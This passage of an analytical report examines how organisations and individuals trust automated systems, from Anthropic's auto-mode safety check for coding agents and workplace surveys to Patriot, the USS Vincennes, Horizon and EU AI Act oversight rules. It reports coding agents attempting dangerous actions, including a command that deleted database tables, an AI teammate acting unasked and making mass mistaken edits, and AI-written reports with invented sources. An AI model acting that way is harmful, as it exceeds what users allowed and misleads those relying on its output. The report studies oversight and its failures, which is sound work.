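That version also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so this is consistent with the 11% it missed in the tester study. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because she had approved something similar earlier. Careless approvals could therefore cause errors in the check that is meant to replace them.

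The check also has trouble with commands that do more than they appear to. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which auto mode allowed a command that did what the user had requested but also deleted three database tables.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is across all sessions.

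Yan's results are less favourable to automation. A different automated reviewer stopped about 54% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than the people who approved each action themselves. The actions also differed. Some only read private information, and people may reasonably disagree about whether an agent should do that. The advantage of an automated check may therefore depend heavily on which actions it has to catch and how attentive the people are.

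Anthropic claims only that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The engineering post calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still recommends that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves. This recommendation is sensible if those people read the prompts more closely than the testers did.

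### Doubt about the plan, approval of the action

Users of coding agents often show the case-level scepticism in the hypothesis when they read a plan or look at the result, but they rarely show it at the permission prompt, which is often the last chance to stop a harmful command.

Developers may reject an agent's plan to ask for a change rather than because they distrust the agent, since they often already know what they want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Plans also give developers more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans are among the most informative things that agents present for approval, while most prompts show only a raw command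 on a single line.

The checking model can explain the gap without any difference in trust. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read, 39% of plans need changing and reading reveals 80% of the problems. Reading the plan is worthwhile if a bad one would waste more than about six minutes. Suppose also that a permission prompt takes ten seconds to read, one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading reveals half of the dangerous ones. Reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would set the developer back more than about five and a half hours. She might reasonably read the plans and approve the prompts without reading them, unless a mistake could destroy something that would take days to replace.

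The data do not show whether organisations overtrust AI, the other half of the hypothesis, because they do not record what employers assumed. If a company's developers resembled Anthropic's testers, the company would be overtrusting them by counting on them to catch most dangerous commands at the prompt. Replacing their review with an automated check because it performed better in a test is not overtrust in itself, but the company could later overtrust the check.

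Anthropic reports that one customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for enterprise customers so that their administrators had time to review the change. The 89% detection rate comes from one set of planted commands, so administrators would have to plant harmless test commands in their own systems to learn how well the check works there.

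## What surveys and workplace studies find about managers and staff

Most surveys about workplace beliefs on AI cover only employees, and few researchers have asked executives and staff the same questions.

### What employees say about their own use

The largest recent survey found that people are wary of AI in general but often careless with it at work. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. University of Melbourne researchers led the work in collaboration with KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. The University of Melbourne reported that more than half of respondents were unwilling to trust AI. Yet 66% of employees had used AI output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI, according to Melbourne Business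 School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*.

These figures do not show how often employees skip the check, or for what kind of work. The 66% could include both someone who once sent an AI-written meeting invitation without reading it and someone who never reads anything the AI writes.

The team had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022. Between the two surveys, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%, while trust in AI tended to fall. Melbourne Business School suggests that people who used AI more learned more about its limitations. The combination of rising use and falling trust resembles the hypothesised pattern of aggregate overtrust and case-level scepticism. But AI systems also improved greatly over those two years, so an organisation that uses AI more is not necessarily overtrusting it.

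British workers describe a similar mixture. In 2026, Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* reported that 58% of 2,900 full-time workers were optimistic about AI at work, but that the most common overriding feeling was "cautious". Some 63% sometimes chose not to use available AI tools. If this figure and Melbourne's 66% held for the same workforce, at least 29% of workers would sometimes avoid AI and at other times use its output unchecked (66 + 63 − 100). Many may also know little about what their employer wants, since 60% of the Henley respondents said their employer had no AI guidelines or they were unsure whether it had any.

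Senior leaders use AI more than non-managers do. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. By the end of that period, the percentage who used AI at least several times a week was in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among non-managers. Leaders may trust AI more, or they may have more work that suits it, such as summarising documents.

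Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. Frequent users who trusted their leaders also reported larger productivity gains from AI. Trust in an employer could make people more willing to use AI, more impressed by it or better at using it. The survey cannot fully separate these explanations, because it recorded perceived productivity and did not measure trust in AI. Makridis is affiliated with Gallup, which sells management advice and so has an interest in finding that management matters.

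### Executives and staff answering the same questions

The best direct comparison of managers and staff covers what they expect AI to achieve. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and asked US employees the same questions. Central banks helped to recruit most of the executives, and the Atlanta Fed's staff verified the identities of those in the US survey. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

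US executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by about 2.3% over the next three years, while employees expected 0.9%. Across the four countries surveyed, 89% of executives reported no change in productivity from AI over the previous three years, and executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Their forecasts may therefore be based more on what they had heard about AI than on its results at their firms. The forecasts could still be right, because AI systems may achieve much more in 2028 than they did in 2024.

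As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the employees did not necessarily work at the same firms as the executives, so some of the gap could reflect differences between firms. The questions also covered productivity and jobs, not whether people believed a particular output. An executive could expect large savings from a tool and still insist that staff check everything it produces.

Vendor surveys use more direct questions about trust and show a much wider gap. In a WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, reported by The Dallas Express, 61% of executives trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 9% of workers. WalkMe sells software meant to help employees use workplace technology, so it benefits if executives believe their staff are resisting AI.

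A second WalkMe survey makes workers look overconfident instead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, reported that 90% of 2,037 US workers felt confident using AI, although only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Lichtenberg noted that WalkMe's chief executive sells the solution to the gap his data describe. The two surveys' results need not conflict, because a worker can feel confident in her ability to use AI and still not trust it with an important decision. But they show that whether workers seem too sceptical or too trusting can depend heavily on which question a survey asks.

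Executives also have doubts about AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) described a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, commissioned by SAS, which sells analytics and AI software. Nearly 90% said that AI agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% trusted such agents. Almost a quarter must therefore have worked at organisations that used agents they did not trust in decisions. An organisation can rely too much on AI even when its leaders don't think highly of it, perhaps because they fear falling behind competitors.

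### Conditional trust among military officers

Military officers are also less trusting than some plans assume. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on AI used for strategic decisions. In a related article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko describes how nearly 100 officers answered questions about AI on the battlefield. Each officer read nine scenarios from an imaginary war and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. The scenarios randomly varied the technology's features, including its precision and whether a human supervised it, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

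The officers trusted the technology more when it was precise, had human supervision and did not kill people. They also cared about how many civilians it would harm and how many soldiers it would save. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

Lushenko contrasts these conditions with new US warfighting concepts, which in his view assume that service members will trust AI automatically. He did not survey the planners, so the contrast is not firm evidence of an optimistic organisation with doubtful staff. A planner who expects troops to trust a system may still have tested it thoroughly. The officers are also not ordinary staff, because the military will draw its generals and admirals from them, so their doubts are some evidence against the idea that senior people generally overtrust AI.

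Junior people were more trusting. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at universities across the United States. They were more willing than the officers to work with AI that misidentified more targets, particularly if the AI contributed most to the mission. In WalkMe's survey, by contrast, the executives were more trusting. But what cadets say about trust may not predict what they do, since the West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment seldom switched to wrong advice.

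These findings don't show whether the officers or the cadets trusted AI to the right degree, because the technology was imaginary and had no record to compare with their ratings. Trust that depends on precision and supervision does at least depend on factors that should affect it. The officers also trusted the technology more when it was subject to international oversight, which may reflect concern about legality more than accuracy. People can therefore trust a system because of who oversees it as well as how well it works.

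### Official approval and personal responsibility

Something similar may happen with office software. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that had introduced a generative AI tool for searching human resources information. An employee could ask about parental leave, for example, and receive a written answer with links to company documents. The researchers surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten.

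Ali and colleagues conclude that employees sometimes trusted answers because they came through an approved platform, rather than because they had checked them. One interviewee said that people at the company "innately trust things internally" and were trusting AI too much. Another, who was responsible for the AI product, said the company always told users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you."

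The evidence for this conclusion is thin because it relies heavily on one person's opinion of their colleagues. In the survey, 13 of the 25 respondents said they never or rarely clicked on the sources, which fits the conclusion, but some questions may have been too trivial to need a check. Respondents found the new tool clearly more helpful than the old search system (3.76 out of 5, compared with 3.12) but trusted it only slightly more (3.92 compared with 3.72). This also fits the conclusion, since people who trusted whatever the company provided would trust both systems about equally, but a sample of 25 is too small to establish it.

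Responsibility seemed to make people more careful. The interviewee responsible for the product asked how anyone could make employees use the tool when they knew they bore the responsibility. The same person would not sell a house based on an AI answer, and described consulting managers, colleagues and family first.

In the checking model, official approval lowers p, the employee's estimate of the chance of error, while personal responsibility raises L, the loss she would bear. Suppose 5% of the tool's answers are wrong, she would lose an hour to a wrong answer, and opening the source takes two minutes and reveals 80% of errors. If she knows the error rate, she expects checking to save 2.4 minutes on average (0.05 × 60 × 0.8), slightly more than it takes, so she checks. If the company's approval convinces her that only 1% of answers are wrong, the expected saving falls to about half a minute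 and she stops checking. She would start again only if she stood to lose more than 250 minutes to a wrong answer, over four times the original hour.

Warning an employee that "the risk is on you" is unlikely to make her check an AI tool's output more carefully if she already knew she would bear the consequences of its errors. It could also lead her to avoid the tool altogether. If she has no practical way to find the errors, the warning mainly determines who gets the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

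Staff can also distrust a tool because management introduced it. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company. The teams had an AI agent in their group chats and shared documents, where it could file bug reports, schedule meetings and join conversations without anyone asking. The researchers worked for the same company, but the interviewers had not helped to build the agent.

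Several people wanted the agent to earn its autonomy as a new colleague would, by doing easy tasks well before taking on harder ones. One, who felt the agent had been "thrust upon us", complained that it had "asserted its space" instead of earning it. Another learned not to trust it and began ignoring it early on. People who felt their team had chosen to experiment with the agent were more patient with its failures.

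The two companies' experiences may differ because one system's errors were easier to notice. A wrong answer about parental leave looks much like a right one, and only the person who asked sees it. At the other company, everyone could see the agent's mistakes. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, and one morning developers found that it had filled their documents with mistaken corrections. Employees may trust an approved system only until they notice it failing.

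People who distrusted the agent could still rely on it by accident. One interviewee described a "bystander effect" in which the agent responded to a request for help in the team chat, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the request, and nobody helped. A team can make this kind of omission error even if nobody believes the agent is competent.

### An unofficial tool for security analysts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes how security analysts at a large US university used an AI tool that lacked formal approval. The researchers built the tool while two of them worked there as analysts. When monitoring software raised an alert, the tool searched the university's logs, judged whether the activity was malicious and drafted a report. An analyst then filed a final report under their own name. The researchers compared the drafts with the final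 reports for 108 alerts that six experienced analysts had chosen to run through the tool.

The analysts used the tool's evidence more often than they accepted its judgement. They kept at least some of the draft text in 91% of cases, but agreed with the tool's verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. They often had good reason to disagree. For example, the tool was unsure about 15 alerts that the analysts closed as harmless. All 15 were triggered by a type of connection that students at the university commonly set up, which the analysts knew but the tool had no way to look up.

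Banstola and colleagues take these corrections and an analyst's discovery of a made-up web address in one draft as signs that the analysts stayed vigilant. They suggest that they would expect some caution because the analysts used the tool at their own risk.

The verdicts suggest that this vigilance was one-sided. The analysts often chose a milder verdict when the tool called an alert malicious or uncertain, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its verdicts that an alert was harmless. Those 38 may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently re-examined the alerts. If any of the verdicts were wrong, the analysts missed a real attack. A detection rate also can't be calculated from the one invention that an analyst caught.

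The analysts ran only three alerts through the tool in its first four weeks, when it gave them no evidence they could check. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the web pages it had consulted, and the analysts used it for 47.9% of their alerts over the last four weeks of the study. Screenshots are a better reason for trust than a manager's approval because they show that a search result is real, but the tool can still misinterpret that result. In one case it looked up a genuine piece of malware that the alert mentioned only as background, and wrongly reported that the malware was on the university's computer.

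Official status may not explain why the analysts checked their tool and the human resources staff trusted theirs. The two groups did different work, and the analysts had to sign their reports. The analysts' tool was also partly official, because managers had decided which analysts could use it. Their caution did not prevent dependence. Towards the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

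Banstola and colleagues do not settle how formal approval would change the analysts' trust. An employer could test this by giving two groups the same tool, telling only one group that management had approved it, and planting the same errors in both groups' drafts.

### Trust and the quality of the work

Even a reliable measure of employees' trust might reveal little about their work. Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. The AI agent tended to build this substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions, so the model looked accurate even though it had predicted nothing. Eleven of the 15 participants who produced a model had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it.

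Participants' trust in AI before the task correlated with their confidence in the results (0.68) and their satisfaction with the AI (0.53), but not significantly with the quality of their work. Trust was also related to how well they understood what they had produced, perhaps because the more trusting participants tended to have more expertise.

The finished work alone could also have misled a manager. The participants who understood their work best had completed an average of 30% of the task, compared with 76% for the others. Asking people how closely they supervised the AI might not have helped. Seven of the 12 less expert participants had described themselves as more hands-on than they turned out to be, and none had described themselves as less so. Some may have been describing their usual work rather than this unfamiliar task. Still, a polished report and a reassuring answer could easily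 give a manager confidence, though neither is a good sign that someone has checked the work.

### Why a trust gap does not show who is wrong

Executives and workers can report different levels of trust in an AI even when they agree about how well it performs. Suppose every executive and worker at a company believes the AI makes the right decision 90% of the time. The executives would be satisfied with 85%, but the workers, who take the blame for mistakes, want 95%. If a survey asked whether they trusted the AI, all the executives would say yes and all the workers would say no.

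Such a difference in standards could partly explain the gap between WalkMe's figures of 61% and 9%. The two groups may also have had different decisions in mind. Asked about a "business-critical" decision, an executive might think of choosing a market, while a customer service worker might think of approving a refund. Equal trust would not be reassuring either, because both groups could be overestimating the same poor system.

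To find out whether managers or staff misjudge a tool, an employer would have to ask both groups to estimate the same quantity, such as its error rate, and then measure it. Suppose an audit finds errors in 5% of the tool's answers. If managers had guessed 1% and staff 5%, only the managers were too trusting. If managers had guessed 5% and staff 20%, only the staff were too sceptical. If managers had guessed 1% and staff 20%, both were wrong. A survey that asked only about trust could find the same gap between managers and staff in all three cases.

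## Case histories of organisations that trusted or doubted their systems

After a serious accident, investigators can often compare what people believed about a system with what it was doing, which is not possible with surveys. Some of the best-documented cases are older than modern AI. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to destroy them. In the cases below, both applied rules that engineers had written, whereas a language model learns patterns from data. But their operators, like reviewers of AI outputs, had to decide whether to act on what the system reported.

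Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis because the two systems work in similar ways. Each can leave identification to its operators, pick out threats for them to engage, or fire by itself unless someone stops it. The Army made automatic firing the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to its sailors, several of whom help identify each aircraft.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

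Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that when the system entered service in 1984, official Army guidance told crews not to use its automatic mode. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew, and its rules handled ambiguous cases badly.

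The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's mind. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army came home full of confidence, which led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. He warned against this in a 1992 paper, without success. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he lost that argument, but auditors' findings from the same year support one of his points, that the Army's confidence went well beyond its evidence.

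Patriot's project manager had assessed the system as successful against 70% of the Scuds. In testimony titled *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the two main documents behind this figure did not support it. A GAO report with the same title and year found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The other engagements may have succeeded too, but the Army had not collected the data needed to tell.

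Recognising friendly aircraft is a different task from intercepting missiles, so even a perfect record against Scuds would have been a poor reason to trust Patriot to do it. Lee and See would call trust based on that record lacking in specificity. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Army was largely right to trust Patriot to defend against missiles, but not to identify aircraft.

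By 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default. The Army had also cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. Trainees practised fixed drills and counted as ready once they had completed them. Kahn and colleagues describe operators who had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. The reason for this approach was that a crew facing dozens of missiles at once would not have time to check each one.

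Yet parts of the military already knew about the weakness. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the share of aircraft positively identified in past exercises in the region "remains too low". The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. This is a clear case of organisational overtrust, because the Army still trained its crews to rely on the identification even though the military had evidence that it was unreliable.

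### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent a friend-or-foe signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. They got no reply and fired, having had about a minute to decide.

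The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were also very broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a limited picture of the airspace. Their training had emphasised generic threats over false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

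Accounts differ on whether the crew decided to fire. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were firing automatically at this stage unless someone overrode them, whereas the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. The crew made a commission error if the ministry is right, but if the battery fired automatically, they failed to stop the system from acting on its mistake.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, interference between radars produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes the officer only meant to prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There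 was no Scud, and the missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The new safeguard gave a person control over the launch, but he either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Blaming him resembles the pattern that Elish describes at Three Mile Island.

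The crews also needed to know how rare real missiles were. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its reports would be wrong. Even at 99.99% accuracy, far above what one officer in Lushenko's survey demanded, crews would have had good reason to doubt an alarm.

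### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was seven minutes into a scheduled flight to Dubai, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its data throughout, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare what the system showed with what the crew reported.

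The crew's first mistake was trusting a reading from another aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his console but left his friend-or-foe equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds as the plane flew away. He received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and announced a possible F-14. The airliner sent only a civilian code throughout its flight.

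The second mistake was to ignore a correct reading. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing steadily, but shortly before the captain decided to fire, a sailor began reporting that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The sailor's console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own screen. He later said that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and had "no reason to doubt them". The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, trusted this adviser and did not usually read the aircraft data himself.

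The adviser trusted his colleagues and never compared their reports with the Aegis display, and the captain relied on the adviser. This looks more like too much trust in the people who were supposed to check, as at Sullivan & Cromwell, than like algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues present the case as a bias against automation, but the record does not show that anyone weighed the Aegis data and rejected them.

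Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official investigation contradicts this. William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. It correctly showed a climbing plane with a civilian code, but a military aircraft can send that code too, so the crew still had to work out what the data meant.

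Officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. The investigating admiral thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis, and the regional commander thought the report of a rapid descent may have been decisive. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings.

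Some people nearby doubted that the aircraft was hostile. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and told the captain it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. His task was easier because he was not in a gunfight and the plane was not heading for his ship.

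It is also unclear how much Navy doctrine contributed. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's scepticism with a training manual that warns that friend-or-foe equipment may malfunction. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what this crew had learned. The manual also told sailors to assume an aircraft was hostile if time was short and they could not get a correct reply. Sailors who followed that advice would distrust the equipment and be more likely to fire.

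### Was the problem trust or procurement?

Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that accidents like these often begin years earlier, when a military orders its software. In the "waterfall" method of development, engineers settle the requirements first, then design, then build, then test. Operators try the system near the end, when changing its basic design would be too expensive. Ding thinks this produces confusing displays and leaves known faults in place, so even capable crews are likely to fail.

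The Aegis case offers some support for this. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to work this out themselves by comparing altitudes at different moments. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then held a single meeting about them, which lasted a few hours. The official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

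An earlier Patriot failure supports Ding's argument more strongly. In February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that grew the longer the computer ran. After more than 100 hours of operation, the battery was searching the wrong part of the sky for the Scud. Two weeks earlier, Israeli data had alerted the Army to a loss of accuracy. Ding reports that specialists had developed a fix but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Doubting Patriot's alarms would not have helped these operators, because the system had missed the missile altogether.

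The later Patriot incidents and the Vincennes are more mixed.

| Accident | Problems in the system's design | Problems in how people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria for recognising missiles, and unreliable identification | Training to fire early, missing identification codes and poor communications |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False tracks, and an automatic mode that left operators few ways to intervene | Launchers on standby with automatic mode still on, and an ambiguous order |
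| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No altitude on the large displays, and no indicator of climb or descent | Officers who passed on reports without checking them |

Design alone cannot explain the Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode, because the mode already existed in 1984, when the guidance advised against it. By 2002 it was the default. Ding also doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. The Tornado inquiry found that a short delay would probably have corrected the error, which gives some reason to disagree. But a crew that waited would have been in danger if the missile had been real.

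A climb indicator might have prevented the false reports on the Vincennes, but the adviser already had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him. In the checking model, a better display would have reduced c, the effort of checking, but might not have changed his behaviour, because he thought his colleagues were almost certainly right.

Ding's comparison case is the software that planned flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. The case shows how early and regular feedback can help, but the evacuation was a single 17-day operation, and its planners were not deciding whether to shoot.

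The two explanations also overlap, because an organisation decides how far to trust a system partly through procurement. Hawley blames both the Army's naive trust and the waterfall method. After the Vincennes, the Pentagon likewise planned both to modify the Aegis displays and to give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The Post Office and Horizon

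People at the UK Post Office questioned its accounting system, Horizon, for years, and the institution overruled them. Horizon, from the technology company Fujitsu, began to reach branches in 1999. When it showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, such shortfalls.

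Kahn and colleagues describe Horizon as a case in which users accepted the system's errors. This fits the managers and investigators who relied on its figures, but many sub-postmasters, who used the system every day, correctly insisted that the figures were wrong. Horizon therefore closely matches the hypothesis that organisations trust a system too much while individuals doubt it in particular cases.

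The 736 prosecutions that Kahn and colleagues cite understate the harm. In the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, its chair, Wyn Williams, wrote that about 1,000 people had been convicted and about 10,000 were eligible for compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

The inquiry also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. But the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. The organisation therefore relied on the system more than some of its own staff had reason to, so correcting their beliefs would not have been enough to change what it did.

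Under the checking model, one possible reason is that the Post Office could recover the missing money from the sub-postmasters, so it had little immediate financial incentive to investigate whether the money was really missing. The sub-postmasters, who bore the loss from a false shortfall, had a strong incentive to check, but they could not see enough of the system's data to prove their case. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not.

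### What transfers to modern AI

A language model can fail in ways that Patriot and Horizon could not, such as inventing a plausible source. Investigators can also usually trace a fault in written rules more easily than an error in a model's output. Few office workers face decisions as urgent as those of a Patriot crew, which may have to decide within a minute whether to fire. The organisational lessons of these cases transfer best, because an employer can still mistake an unmeasured run of successes for reliability or penalise the person who notices an error.

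Faulty output can pass an organisation's review even without such time pressure, as it did in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid about A$440,000 for the report, which assessed the system it used to penalise jobseekers who missed their obligations, and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book that did not exist. In October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. A corrected version removed several invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

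Neither the firm that wrote the report nor the department that accepted it caught the errors. The first version did not disclose the use of AI, so the department's readers had less reason to suspect invented sources. Rudge spotted the false book because he knew the field, but a reader without that knowledge would have had to look it up. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but a reader who finds invented sources has good reason to wonder how carefully anyone checked the rest.

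The published errors cannot show whether Deloitte's reviewers checked the references and missed the problem or never looked at them. The first failure would call for better ways of detecting false references, and the second for making sure that somebody checks them.

### Why accidents cannot give rates

The Vincennes investigators could be more specific because they had the data tapes. Several of the crew remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the tapes showed it at almost 13,000. One crew member probably remembered the altitude from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, investigators might have believed that the plane was descending when the ship fired. A well-recorded case can show in detail how several people missed an error, and can rule out plausible explanations.

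The Patriot record from 2003 cannot show how often crews accepted false alarms. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25%, because he includes an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery. Dividing the two aircraft by all 41,000 coalition flights gives about 0.005%. Each figure is correct on its own terms, but calculating the share of false alarms that crews accepted would also require a count of those they recognised and ignored, which rarely lead to an inquiry. In the West Point experiment, researchers could count such rejections because they decided when the advice was wrong.

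The same gap prevents a fair comparison of the two services, because we would need to include the occasions when each crew correctly held fire. The crews also faced different threats in different wars. The record therefore does not show that the Navy's doctrine was safer, even though Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in a month and Aegis is known mainly for one disaster.

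## What laws and official guidance require of human overseers

The Army, the Navy and the Post Office largely decided for themselves how much to trust their systems and the people who ran them. Lawmakers have begun to restrict that choice for AI, and some of their rules mention automation bias. Most of the rules aim to make the person checking an output more careful or better equipped. It is less clear whether any of them requires an organisation to measure how many errors that person catches.

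### Article 14 and related duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them. A software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a bank that uses it to recruit is a deployer. The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education or asylum, and those used as safety components in certain products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

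Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* would require the software company to enable the bank's recruiters to understand the tool's limitations, interpret its rankings correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the tool safely. The company would also have to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on an output automatically. It has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves it some room to argue about how much is enough.

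The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate.

Requiring two checkers to confirm a match means that fewer false matches are confirmed but more true ones are rejected. Suppose each checker confirms 20% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. Both would confirm 4% of the false matches (0.2 × 0.2), but at least one would reject 19% of the true matches (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the same faces fool both checkers, they will confirm more than 4% of the false matches.

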